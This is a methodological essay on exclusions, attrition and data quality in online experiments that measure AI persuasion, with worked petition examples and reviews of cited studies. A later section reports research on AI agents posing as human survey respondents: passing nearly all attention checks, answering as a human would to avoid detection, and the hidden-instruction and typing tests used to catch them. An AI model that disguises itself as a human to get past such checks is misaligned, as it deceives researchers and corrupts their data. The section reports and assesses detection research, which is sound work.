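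In this case, the evidence that people would accept a nuclear strike if it worked better was even stronger in the full sample. Excluding participants therefore did not exaggerate the main finding, an accusation that researchers often worry about.

Although similar shares failed in the 90% and 45% conditions (6.4% and 7.5%), the people who failed differed in party, religion, region and race as well as in sex. If each group started as half women, dropping those who failed would leave 51.7% women in one group and 48.9% in the other. Even if men and women differed by 20 percentage points in their support for a strike, this imbalance would shift the estimate by only about 0.6 points. Differences in unmeasured traits could add to that.

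Aronow and colleagues calculated how large the problem could be in the worst case. The petition example illustrates their calculation. In the version where 500 of the 2,000 people in each group fail a check, 255 of the remaining 1,500 sign in the treatment group and 195 of 1,500 in the control group. The 4-point difference is entirely false, but the researcher doesn't know this. As many as 500 of those who passed in the treatment group might have failed in the control group. If none of these 500 signed, the signing rate among the other 1,000 is 25.5%. If all 255 signers are among the 500, the rate is zero. By the same reasoning, the control group's rate could be from 0 to 19.5%, so the effect on people who would pass in either group could be anywhere from −19.5 to +25.5 points.

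If only 40 people per group failed and the signing rates among those who passed stayed the same, the range would be roughly 2 to 6 points. That is much more informative, but it still allows an error of about 2 points in either direction. In the nuclear-weapons experiment, the ranges for the different conditions overlapped, so the data could not fully distinguish between the conditions for people who would always pass.

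Prior beliefs can also lead participants to fail a manipulation check. Varaine had participants read an invented news story about economic decline or prosperity and then say which it had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy, and excluding those who answered wrongly appeared to confirm a hypothesis that Varaine considers probably false.

Suppose half the participants are pessimists about the economy and half are optimists. Everyone whose story matches their beliefs passes the check, but a fifth of those whose story contradicts their beliefs fail. The failure rate is then 10% in both groups, but pessimists make up 56% of those who remain in the decline group and 44% of those who remain in the prosperity group. If pessimists are 20 percentage points more likely to support some policy, the researcher will find an effect of about 2 points even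 if neither story changed anyone's mind. An error of that size matters when the true effect of an AI-written message may be only a few points.

### Exclusions in experiments with AI

In the search-summary experiment by Xu and colleagues, the treatment groups saw a page with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of something such as raw milk or water fluoridation. The control group's page had no summary. After participants had seen the page, they were asked whether it had included a summary. Someone who skimmed the page and remembered no summary would be wrong in a treatment group but right in the control group. Excluding people who answered wrongly would therefore tend to remove skimmers from the treatment groups but keep them in the control group, much like dropping only the treated participants who never opened the petition appeal.

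Xu and colleagues kept all 2,004 people in their main analysis. They argued that the label on the summary was small and that some people may have read the text without realising that AI had written it. Those who missed the summary still spent an average of 91 seconds on the page, compared with 101 seconds for those who noticed it. This small difference is a good reason not to treat a wrong answer as proof that someone ignored the message.

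They then repeated the tests without the 387 people who had answered wrongly and found the same pattern. The share of variation in attitudes associated with the summaries, after allowing for the other variables in the model, rose from 5.2% to 5.9%. The excluded people may have diluted the effect, the exclusion may have introduced some bias, or both. Reassuringly, removing almost a fifth of the sample changed little, but the full-sample result is the one to rely on.

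The main analysis had another post-treatment problem. It controlled for participants' familiarity with the topic and their trust in AI, which the survey measured after showing the page, so the summaries could have affected either answer. However, the controls made very little difference to the main result. On a six-point scale, attitudes averaged 3.81 with a summary of benefits, 3.43 with no summary and 3.05 with a summary of harms. The raw differences from the control group are 0.38 in each direction, and the adjusted estimates are 0.375 and −0.398. The finding that summaries of benefits were more persuasive for people unfamiliar with the topic is less secure because, as in the experiment about Eid, it compares people according to an answer they gave after treatment.

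Fan and colleagues excluded far more people, analysing 274 of the 469 who started. Most of those excluded, 156 people, either failed the initial trap question or did not finish the study. Excluding people who failed the question does not bias the comparison, because they answered it before assignment. Excluding people who dropped out is harmless only if they also left before assignment, and the combined figure does not separate dropouts from people who failed the question.

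Another 37 people failed a second check, which came after the tutorial and the attempt at persuasion, and two exceeded the limit on conversation length. The check differed between the three scenarios. People whom the chatbot had asked for a donation had to recognise the name of the charity, and those who had discussed hotels had to recognise the part of New York. Those from whom the chatbot had tried to extract money had to remember how much they could spend and divide it by two, which seems harder. That may be part of the reason why the final sample contained only 76 people in this scenario, compared with 106 in the donation scenario and 92 in the hotel scenario.

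The 39 people excluded at this stage were 12% of the 313 who reached it. Fan and colleagues report that the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%, p = 0.045). The tutorial may have affected who failed the check by leaving some people more alert, or more tired, by the time they reached the chatbot. The result is so close to the threshold that even a modest difference in who failed could determine whether it is significant. An analysis that included the 39 would make the finding considerably easier to trust.

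Chen and colleagues showed participants a video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or showed them no video, and then asked them to rate the models' mental capacities. All exclusions came after treatment. The check asked about the survey, which was the same for everyone, so the correct answer did not depend on the group. But the study took a median of 14 minutes with a video and 6.5 minutes without one, and people may pay less attention after a longer session. The researchers registered their exclusion rules in advance, which prevents them from choosing whichever rule gives the best result but does not stop the videos from influencing who fails. The low exclusion rate of 3.9% provides more protection against the resulting bias.

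Researchers can also test whether their exclusions affect the results by repeating the analysis with a looser rule. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) did this in *Replication of analyses retaining subjects who failed attention checks*, using their experiment on whether an AI chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. They had originally removed anyone who failed even one of six attention checks. When they kept everyone who passed at least three, the results were substantively identical, so the findings did not depend on removing people who failed one to three checks. Both analyses still excluded people who failed four or more, however, and if any of the checks came after the treatment, these exclusions could bias both analyses in the same way.

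### Where to place checks and how to report them

Montgomery and colleagues recommend putting every attention check before randomisation, even one whose content is unrelated to the experiment. A treatment can bore people, upset them or give them a lot to remember, and any of these could affect whether they notice an instruction to tick "strongly agree". This seems especially likely when one group has a long conversation with a chatbot and the other has none.

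A manipulation check has to come after the treatment, but researchers can use it to compare whole groups without removing anyone. Fan and colleagues did this well by asking both groups a separate set of questions about language models. The difference between the groups suggested that the tutorial had taught people something. Aronow and colleagues also suggest using manipulation checks in a pilot study, so that if many people fail, researchers can rewrite the message or the question before the real experiment.

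The main objection to early questions is that they can change how people respond to the treatment, which researchers call priming. Blackwell and colleagues discuss a survey experiment in Kenya that tested whether campaign speeches about land rights win votes, particularly among people who feel insecure about their own land. Asking about land before the speech might make everyone think about the issue and so weaken the speech's effect, but asking afterwards would let the speech influence the answer. Horowitz and Klaus, who ran the experiment, therefore randomised whether the question came before or after the speech.

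Unlike exclusion, priming leaves the comparison between groups fair, because both groups answer the early question. But the comparison then measures the effect on people who have just answered that question. Blackwell and colleagues show how to calculate the largest possible error if the question can only push the outcome in one direction. In that case, if the question changes the outcome of at most 1% of people in each group, the estimated effect can differ from the effect without the question by at most 1 percentage point. In the petition example, an early question about the cause would have to change the decisions of at least 3% of people in one of the groups to account for the whole 3-point effect.

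The evidence suggests that priming is often small. Blackwell and colleagues cite Sheagley and Clifford, who repeated several experiments with the background questions either just before the treatment or in an earlier survey and got similar results. Albertson and Jessee found that the placement of a question made little difference in one experiment. Aronow and colleagues randomised the position of their background questions and found no significant effect. These results don't rule out priming in a particular study, and Sheagley and Clifford warn against generalising too far.

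Attention checks could also make people read the message more carefully. Hauser and Schwarz's *It's a Trap!*, which Varaine cites, reports that trap questions prompt more systematic thinking on tricky tasks. A persuasive message might then have a different effect than it would on someone scrolling through a phone. Asking the questions in a separate survey some days earlier reduces this risk, but some participants will not come back.

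Researchers can also report results with and without participants who fail the checks. SurveyEngine's *The science of attention checks*, a guide from a survey company, recommends analysing the full sample, then those who passed every check, then those who failed at least one. It suggests that attention is not a significant source of bias if the conclusions are similar in all three. I think this is the wrong test, because a message that works should have a larger effect on people who read it, so the results should differ even when nothing has gone wrong.

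Suppose the researcher in the petition example gives everyone a practice passage before assignment, and 80% of readers and 20% of skippers pass. Offering the appeal raises signing by 4.3 percentage points among those who pass, 1.4 points among those who fail, and 3 points in the full sample. Each figure is unbiased for its group, and they differ because the people who passed were more likely to open the appeal. If the check had come after the appeal, only the full-sample figure would be guaranteed to be unbiased. The other two could be biased even if they happened to match it.

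## Participants who leave before the end

A researcher can choose to keep participants who fail a check, but can't recover the answers of someone who closes the browser before giving any. If the treatment affects who leaves, this attrition biases the comparison in the same way as deliberately dropping people. Experiments with chatbots are especially prone to this because talking to a persuasive chatbot usually demands more of people than the control task.

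### Why AI conversations lose people

A conversation takes longer than reading a short text, and participants have to type. Waiting for replies may also put people off, particularly in studies that compare AI with human persuaders. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, while the AI began replying in under a second.

Some participants leave after the chatbot fails. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In its second study, eight of the 26 people who dropped out never saw a message from the AI model because the first request to it failed. Dropout was 5.1% among people assigned to the full debunking conversation and lower in the other two groups. Excluding the people whose first request failed, dropout was still higher in the debunking group, at 3.7%, so these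 failures explain only part of the gap.

Voice conversations add more obstacles to taking part. Of the 254 people missing from the final analysis in *The AI's Poker Face*, 107 never opened the web application and another 92 opened it but never had a conversation. These people left before hearing any of the AI's arguments, but the prospect of talking aloud might have driven them away. That would matter most in a study where the control group only had to read.

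Participants may also dislike the message. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments shortly after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Half the participants talked with a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the event. A quarter debated with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs make better companions, and a quarter read a list of facts about the event. Both chats lasted at least five rounds. The percentages below are approximate because they are based on the planned group sizes.

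| People who left | Debunking chat | Cats-or-dogs chat | List of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump experiment | 32 (8%) | 3 (2%) | 0 |
| Kirk experiment | 28 (3%) | 12 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The two chats lost roughly similar shares of people in the Kirk experiment, but not in the Trump experiment. Length and typing alone should have caused similar losses in both chats, so being argued with may have driven people away in the Trump experiment.

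A dull control task can also make people leave, and they will probably differ from those who leave the treatment group. An opponent of a cause may abandon a chatbot that argues for it, while a keen campaigner may get bored with a control chat about recycling. Suppose the appeal in the petition example persuades nobody, so 280 of the 2,000 people in each group (14%) would sign if everyone stayed. Then 80 people (4%) leave each group. If those who leave the treatment group are all opponents who would never have signed, 280 of the remaining 1,920 sign (14.6%). If half of those who leave the control group would have signed, 240 of the remaining 1,920 sign (12.5%). The researcher finds an effect of about 2 percentage points, although the appeal has no effect and the dropout rates are equal.

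### False effects from dropout

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, ran standard social psychology tasks online and lost between 30% and 50% of the people who started. They showed that ignoring dropout could lead to absurd conclusions, such as that imagining putting on eyeliner makes people lose weight.

*Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, Collins's magazine report on the research, describes an experiment in which participants had to write about either eyeliner or aftershave. Many left when they saw the task. Those who finished the eyeliner task weighed about 23 pounds less than those who finished the aftershave one, and 43% of them were women, compared with 30%. The difference in sex probably explains only part of the weight gap. If men weigh 30 pounds more than women on average, it would account for about 4 of the 23 pounds. The rest must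 come from chance or from other differences between the people who stayed.

False effects are harder to spot when they are plausible. In another of the experiments, 198 people gave their position on gun control, half were asked to explain it in writing, and everyone who stayed then gave their position again. In the writing group, 36% left before the end, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody left the control group. These departures made the writing group appear to become more supportive of restrictions, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of thinking the issue through.

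For example, if a writing group starts with 100 people, half of them opponents, and 30 of the 36 people who leave are opponents, the share of opponents falls from 50% to 31% without anyone changing their mind. The researcher could detect this by comparing the first set of answers from the people who remain in each of the two groups, because those answers would differ even before anyone wrote anything.

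### Counting participants from recruitment to analysis

Readers can judge the risk only if researchers report who left and when. *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) examined all 131 experimental articles published in one specialist journal from 2014 to 2021. Of these, 60% never mentioned attrition. Another 33 acknowledged some attrition, but only three of those clearly analysed and accounted for it.

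Orchinik and Rand give a full count for their experiments on warnings about AI persuasion:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 2,361 | 1,555 |
| Failed attention or bot checks | 312 | 144 |
| Left before assignment | 36 | 60 |
| Randomly assigned | 2,013 | 1,351 |
| Left after assignment | 21 | 135 |
| Analysed | 1,992 | 1,216 |

Orchinik and Rand also report dropout by group. The first experiment lost 1.2% of the control group and 0.9% of the people who saw a general warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade. The second lost 7.9% of the control group, 10.3% of those who saw the general warning and 11.6% of those who also learned which way the chatbot would argue. Only this last group's dropout came close to differing significantly from the control group's (p = 0.064). Across both experiments, warnings reduced persuasion by an estimated 48.1%, or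 45.9% without that last group.

This is only mildly reassuring, because leaving out one group does not address dropout in the others. The first experiment provides better evidence, since it lost only about 1% of people after assignment and still found that the warning reduced persuasion.

We can roughly check whether dropout explains the second experiment's result by assuming that the more specific warning made some people leave but never made anyone stay. About 4% of the controls who finished would then have left if they had seen it. For these people to account for the whole estimated effect of −3.5 points, the chatbot would have had to move them 87 points further than the other controls on a 100-point scale, which is hardly credible. But the 95% confidence interval ended at −0.06, and that end would reach zero if the chatbot had moved them just 1.5 points further than the other controls.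 Dropout probably didn't create the effect, but it could easily have determined whether this result was statistically significant.

A page-by-page count can help show why people left. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. Among people who reached the last page shared by all groups, 6.3% of the control group did not finish, compared with 8.2% and 8.1% of the two disclosure groups. Only five of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure left while it was on the screen, and ten more left between the disclosure and the chat. The disclosure itself therefore seems to have caused few people, if any, to leave.

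### When no human partner is available

Participants can also end up in a different group from their original assignment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advisers with human advisers on reasoning questions. The human advisers were other participants, who had to be online at the same time. The computer assigned people to the human condition with 70% probability, but moved them to the AI condition if no partner turned up within three minutes. Of the 141 people who received AI advice, 66 (47%) had been moved from the human condition.

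When participants who can't find a partner are moved to the AI group, assignment is no longer purely random because it depends partly on when they took part. People who take part at quiet times are less likely to find a partner, and they may differ from other participants in age, work or how easily they change their minds. If they are easier to persuade, the AI will appear more persuasive than it is.

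Across all questions, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues repeated the analysis without the people who had been reassigned and still found a clear advantage for the AI. Excluding them helps but doesn't fully restore the random comparison, because some of the people first assigned to the AI would never have found a human partner, whereas everyone in the human group did. Comparing treated readers with a control group that includes skippers creates the same kind of imbalance.

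Even so, the 18-point gap is probably too large for this to explain. If a fifth of participants would have failed to find a partner, the AI would have had to succeed 90 percentage points more often with them than with everyone else. Future studies could avoid the problem by waiting until two people are available before randomising whether they talk to each other or to an AI.

### What attrition tests can detect

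Researchers usually test whether the dropout rate differs between groups, but the result depends heavily on sample size, so a study can pass simply because it is small. Suppose that in the petition example 96% of the treatment group and 98% of the control group finish. With 2,000 people in each group, the 2-point gap is 3.7 standard errors from zero. With 200 in each group, it is only 1.2 standard errors (p = 0.24), although the average bias is the same.

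As with failed checks, equal dropout rates don't rule out bias, because different kinds of people may leave each group. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, explains that comparing the baseline answers of those who stayed can detect this only if the researcher measured something on which the two sets of dropouts differ. A baseline rating of the petition's cause is therefore likely to be more useful than age or sex.

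Panels can make it harder to learn what kinds of people left. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 86 of the 91 people who dropped out had formally returned the study on Prolific, which hides the demographic details of people who return a study. Researchers can help address this by asking the most important background questions in the survey before assignment, if the panel's rules and the participants' consent allow them to keep the answers.

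### Calculating bounds on the effect

When dropout may have biased the result, researchers can calculate the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data. In the petition example, suppose again that 96% of the treatment group and 98% of the control group finish. If 17% of those who finish in the treatment group sign (about 326 of 1,920) and 14% of those who finish in the control group sign (about 274 of 1,960), the apparent effect is 3 points.

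Lee developed a method for this problem while studying a job-training programme, where wages could be observed only for people who had jobs. The method assumes that treatment affects dropout in one direction only. Here, that means the appeal may cause some people to leave, but everyone who finishes in the treatment group would also have finished in the control group.

Under this assumption, all 1,920 people who finish in the treatment group would have finished in either group. The 1,960 who finish in the control group include people of this kind and about 40 others who would have left if they had received the appeal. These 40 are (0.98 − 0.96) / 0.98, or 2.04%, of the controls who finish. The researcher can't identify them, but can calculate what happens in the two extreme cases:

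- **None of the 40 signed.** The other 1,920 controls then account for all 274 signatures, a rate of 14.3%. The effect is 17.0 − 14.3 = 2.7 points.
- **All 40 signed.** The other 1,920 controls then account for only 234 signatures, a rate of 12.2%. The effect is 17.0 − 12.2 = 4.8 points.

Leaving aside sampling error, the effect on people who would finish in either group is therefore between 2.7 and 4.8 points.

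The assumption would be wrong if the neutral text bored some people who would have stayed to read the appeal. The bounds that Aronow and colleagues developed for manipulation checks allow for this. Since 40 people left the control group, up to 40 of those who finished in the treatment group might have left if they had been controls. Since 80 people left the treatment group, up to 80 of the controls who finished might have left if they had received the appeal. Removing 40 people from the treatment group and 80 from the control group leaves 1,880 in each. The lowest rates below assume that everyone removed had signed, and the highest assume that none had.

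| | Lowest possible signing rate | Highest possible signing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 286 / 1,880 = 15.2% | 326 / 1,880 = 17.3% |
| Control group | 194 / 1,880 = 10.3% | 274 / 1,880 = 14.6% |

The smallest possible effect is 15.2 − 14.6 = 0.6 points, and the largest is 17.3 − 10.3 = 7.0 points.

Sampling error widens both ranges. With a 95% confidence interval, Lee's bounds run from roughly 0.4 to 7.2 points, while the other bounds extend below zero. So even though only 2% to 4% of people left, the researcher's conclusion about whether the appeal works at all depends on the assumption about who leaves.

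In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, 74 of the 91 people who dropped out left on the briefing pages, before rating any claims. The two groups whose briefings covered misinformation strategies lost 25 and 17 people at this stage, compared with 10 or 11 in each of the other groups. For one of the main comparisons, the estimate was 0.23 on the study's scale and Lee's bounds were 0.05 to 0.43. Both bounds are positive, so under Lee's assumption differential dropout could not have reversed the estimate's direction. However, the 95% confidence interval around the bounds ran from −0.28 to 0.76, so chance could have reversed it.

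Bounds are much less useful when many people are missing. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested ways of working with AI during a day of workplace training. For one task, 37% of the control group and 55% of the treatment group produced no document, so Lee's method would remove about 29% of the control group's documents. Removing the same share of controls in the petition example would give bounds of about −3 and +17 points.

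A simpler method fills in the missing answers with the most extreme possible values. If all 80 people missing from the treatment group would have signed and none of the 40 missing controls would have, the effect is 6.6 points. The opposite assumption gives 0.6. This range is for the average effect among all 4,000 people, and it requires no assumption about why some of them left. The method works reasonably well here because the outcome is yes or no and few people are missing. In Lee's study, where more than 40% of people had no wage to measure, it gave a range from about −75% to +80%.

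Sometimes the outcome is known even for participants who leave. If the researcher only wants to know who signed during the study, anyone who left before the signing page did not sign. The ITT then includes everyone, and is 326 / 2,000 minus 274 / 2,000, or 2.6 percentage points.

Costello and colleagues had no such direct record of people's final beliefs. They kept those who left in the analysis by setting their final ratings equal to their first ones, which assumes that the conversation would not have changed their minds. This often makes an effect look smaller, but it could overstate the chatbot's effect if some people left because its arguments had strengthened their belief in the conspiracy. The researchers therefore also calculated Lee bounds. In both experiments, the bounds excluded zero for every effect that had been significant in the main analysis. In the Trump experiment, however,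 the confidence intervals around the bounds included zero for the comparison with the list of facts.

### Preventing dropout and correcting for it

A control task of the same length and format removes some of the reasons for differential dropout. The cats-or-dogs chat worked well for this in the Kirk experiment, but the Trump experiment shows that matching the length may not be enough when people object to the message.

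Assigning people to groups as late as possible also helps, because those who dislike typing or have a poor connection can leave during the opening questions or a short practice chat, before assignment. In the Kirk experiment, technical errors stopped 63 people before assignment, so excluding them could not bias the comparison. The same errors during the debunking chat could have created a difference between the groups.

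Clear warnings about the work involved can reduce late dropout. Zhou and Fishbach halved attrition by stressing at the outset that people should finish what they started, and by having each person type a one-line promise to answer open-ended questions. Such instructions keep the comparison fair if they come before assignment, although the result will describe people who are willing to do the work.

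If many people leave anyway, researchers can contact a random sample of them and offer more money for an answer. In the petition example, suppose the researcher contacts half of those who left, 40 from the treatment group and 20 from the control group, and they all answer. If four of the 40 and three of the 20 sign, each signature counts twice, because each person contacted also represents someone the researcher did not contact. The totals become 334 of 2,000 in the treatment group and 280 of 2,000 in the control group, an effect of 2.7 points. Lo and colleagues suggest combining this method with bounds, which can cover the people who still don't reply. But someone who answers a week later may not answer as they would have on the day.

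Weighting is cheaper because it uses only data the researcher already has. Participants who finish count for more if they resemble those who left. If 90% of graduates finish but only 75% of non-graduates do, each graduate who finishes counts as 1 / 0.90 = 1.11 people and each non-graduate who finishes counts as 1 / 0.75 = 1.33. This removes the bias only if, within each group of the experiment, people who left would on average have answered like those who stayed and had the same recorded characteristics. That is doubtful when a chatbot annoys people into leaving, because two people of the same age, education and initial opinion may react to it very differently.

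Weighting can still change a conclusion. About a month after the Kirk experiment, 872 of the people who had believed a conspiracy theory about the killing completed a follow-up survey. Those from the debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other conspiracy theories (p = 0.044). When Costello and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to return, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.16).

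## Bots and AI-assisted answers in online panels

A participant who leaves is at least visibly missing. A complete set of answers can be harder to judge, because a chatbot may have written some of them or software may have taken the whole survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three ways this can happen:

- **AI-assisted responses.** A human participant takes the survey but uses a chatbot to produce some of the answers.
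- **Agents launched by a panel member.** Someone with a panel account opens the survey and hands it to an AI agent to complete.
- **Agents living inside a panel.** Software runs an account of its own, and finds and completes surveys over a long period without human involvement.

An identity check at sign-up may keep out bots with no human behind them, but it won't stop a verified member from handing the next survey to an AI agent. The damage also depends on how the member uses AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with one question may still have read the message and formed a view, while someone who hands the survey to an agent may never have seen the message.

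*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI can affect a study even when it writes none of the answers, because participants may suspect that AI is involved. This could matter in experiments that compare human with AI persuaders, since a participant who mistakes a human debater for a chatbot may react differently to the same argument.

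### The earlier scare about bots

In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of their Mechanical Turk responses came from humans, and attributed the rest to bots because the answers were so poor. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) replied in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* that the share of usable participants was unusually low, and that researchers cannot leave data quality to the platforms. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Sulik objected that Webb and Tangney had skipped basic quality checks, counted people who never finished, and treated failed attention checks as evidence of bots. The survey was also long and dull for what it paid, which would make many humans careless.

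Later research found that people had given many such answers. A team that included Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, studied Mechanical Turk workers with a record of giving poor data. The team showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The researchers also invited people whose answers looked automated to video interviews. They met people in other countries who often spoke little English and were taking surveys for the money.

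Litman's team did this work between 2018 and 2023, so we can infer little from it about how many AI agents take surveys now. It does show that nonsensical answers are poor evidence of a bot. Unusual response times can also mislead. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have produced the unusual response times in one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov (2026) argued in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that such times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but they also published videos of AI agents completing three typical behavioural tasks.

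### What AI agents can pass

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) gave an AI agent 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, with a new invented identity each time. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%, all on two of the 20 questions. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

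Passing an attention check cannot show that a participant is human, since Westwood's AI agent passed 99.8% of them. To save time, Westwood ran most of these trials without a survey page and tested only the content of the agent's answers, so the result does not show whether the agent would pass a check on typing or mouse movements.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 tests for AI into a survey, which 211 people took in person and various AI agents took online. Five of the tests worked well. Fewer than 2% of the people failed each one, compared with more than 40% of commercial agents given simple instructions. One checked for unnatural typing, and another asked for knowledge that few humans have. Two used hidden instructions that only software can read, and the fifth was reCAPTCHA v3, a Google tool that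 scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot.

Every commercial agent working alone failed at least one of these five tests, even with an extended version of Westwood's instructions. Six agents built by outside experts who had not seen the survey also failed at least one. Agents did better with human help. With that help, Atlas, a commercial agent, failed only 67% of the time, though a flaw in the survey may have contributed to that result. A final agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, passed the four it attempted.

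That last agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Westwood had estimated that an agent could complete a typical survey for about five cents. Fraud therefore appears to cost much more when a survey uses a varied set of tests than when it uses familiar questions, although both costs will probably fall as models improve.

### Counts from live panels

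Capable AI agents threaten a study only if someone uses them in it. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms to measure how often this happens (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*). An automated check flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were of poor quality, whereas AI agents that the researchers ran through the survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. This suggests that the flagged responses came from scripted bots rather than AI agents.

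Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, and two of the researchers work there, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In a test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. With samples of this size, either error rate could be as high as about 2.4%. The 125 surveys also came from only five agents, so the test is weak evidence of how well the tool would detect others. Outside researchers can't check the tool's accuracy because Prolific has not given them access to it.

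Zhang and colleagues used their own five tests on seven platforms and found higher rates. The share of respondents who failed at least one test was 6.0% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. The 3.6-point difference between Prolific and the in-person group has a standard error of about 2 points, so the result is compatible with almost no AI use on Prolific or with 7%. Some online participants may also have failed because they looked up or pasted answers without using AI. The Mechanical Turk figure matters mostly for interpreting existing studies, since the platform stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

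AI-assisted responses need a different detection method, because a human is present and may pass every test for agents. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, looking for conversations that overlapped with a survey and supplied an answer to it. Participants had used ChatGPT to help with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). Twenty-one people, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of these AI-assisted submissions. Without them, the rate falls to 0.40%.

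Participants used ChatGPT for more than essay questions. About half of the assisted submissions included help with a rating, a choice or an exact answer, and 55% included help with a subjective response such as an attitude. ChatGPT use can therefore also affect experiments that measure persuasion with rating scales.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports three Prolific studies that recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants. The researchers looked for people who had pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answer required, then compared the keystrokes with the answer by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted text they could not have typed, even though the studies included measures to deter this. The text could have come from a chatbot or from another person.

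*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a short survey on drones and privacy that was run on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin flagged people who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted to using AI, who made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each sample had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four people and the true rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance.

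Finally, Westwood and Frederick audited one platform using typing speed and pasting. Sehgal and colleagues give their estimate as 4.4%.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses flagged as agents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five tests for AI | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.00% | – |
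| Asher and colleagues | People who submitted text they had not typed | about 9% | – |
| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted repeatedly or admitted using AI | 8% | 83.7% |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they counted. In the group observed by Sehgal and colleagues, 68% of people had used ChatGPT on a survey at least once. This is consistent with a rate of 1% of submissions because each person had completed about 1,750 surveys on average. A researcher running one experiment needs the rate per submission, because the share of panel members who have ever used AI makes the problem look much worse.

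Self-reports are also unreliable. Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate sample of Prolific members whether they had ever used AI on a study, and 11% said yes. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true, which let them admit to AI use without revealing it individually, and this method gave 14%. But about 63% of the sample used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it on a survey, the true figure would be at least 43%. The people who donated their histories may be unusual, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

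The task also matters. Sehgal and colleagues covered more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, many of which probably gave participants little reason to consult a chatbot. Asher and colleagues, like Xu and Malkin, looked at studies that required writing. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, considers text-rich tasks the most vulnerable. A persuasion experiment in which participants must type to a chatbot for seven minutes is more like these writing tasks than a multiple-choice survey, so 1% may be too low an estimate for it.

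Each method also has limitations. Chat histories don't cover agents or other AI services, and three-quarters of the donors used other services more than once a month. Even if those services tripled the count, the rate would be only 3%. Keystroke records cover every service but can't identify the source of pasted text.

When AI agents are rare, a large share of the respondents flagged are false alarms. Suppose 1% of the 4,000 respondents in the petition example are agents, and a set of tests catches all of them but also flags 2.4% of humans. The tests would flag 40 agents and about 95 humans. The researcher would report a rate of 3.4%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the respondents excluded would be human.

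### The dispute over how serious the threat is

Westwood argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. On this view, even a few AI agents are dangerous because their erroneous answers look sensible and may match what the researcher hopes to see. Westwood doesn't claim that agents dominate panels, and doubts that anyone can measure exactly how many there are.

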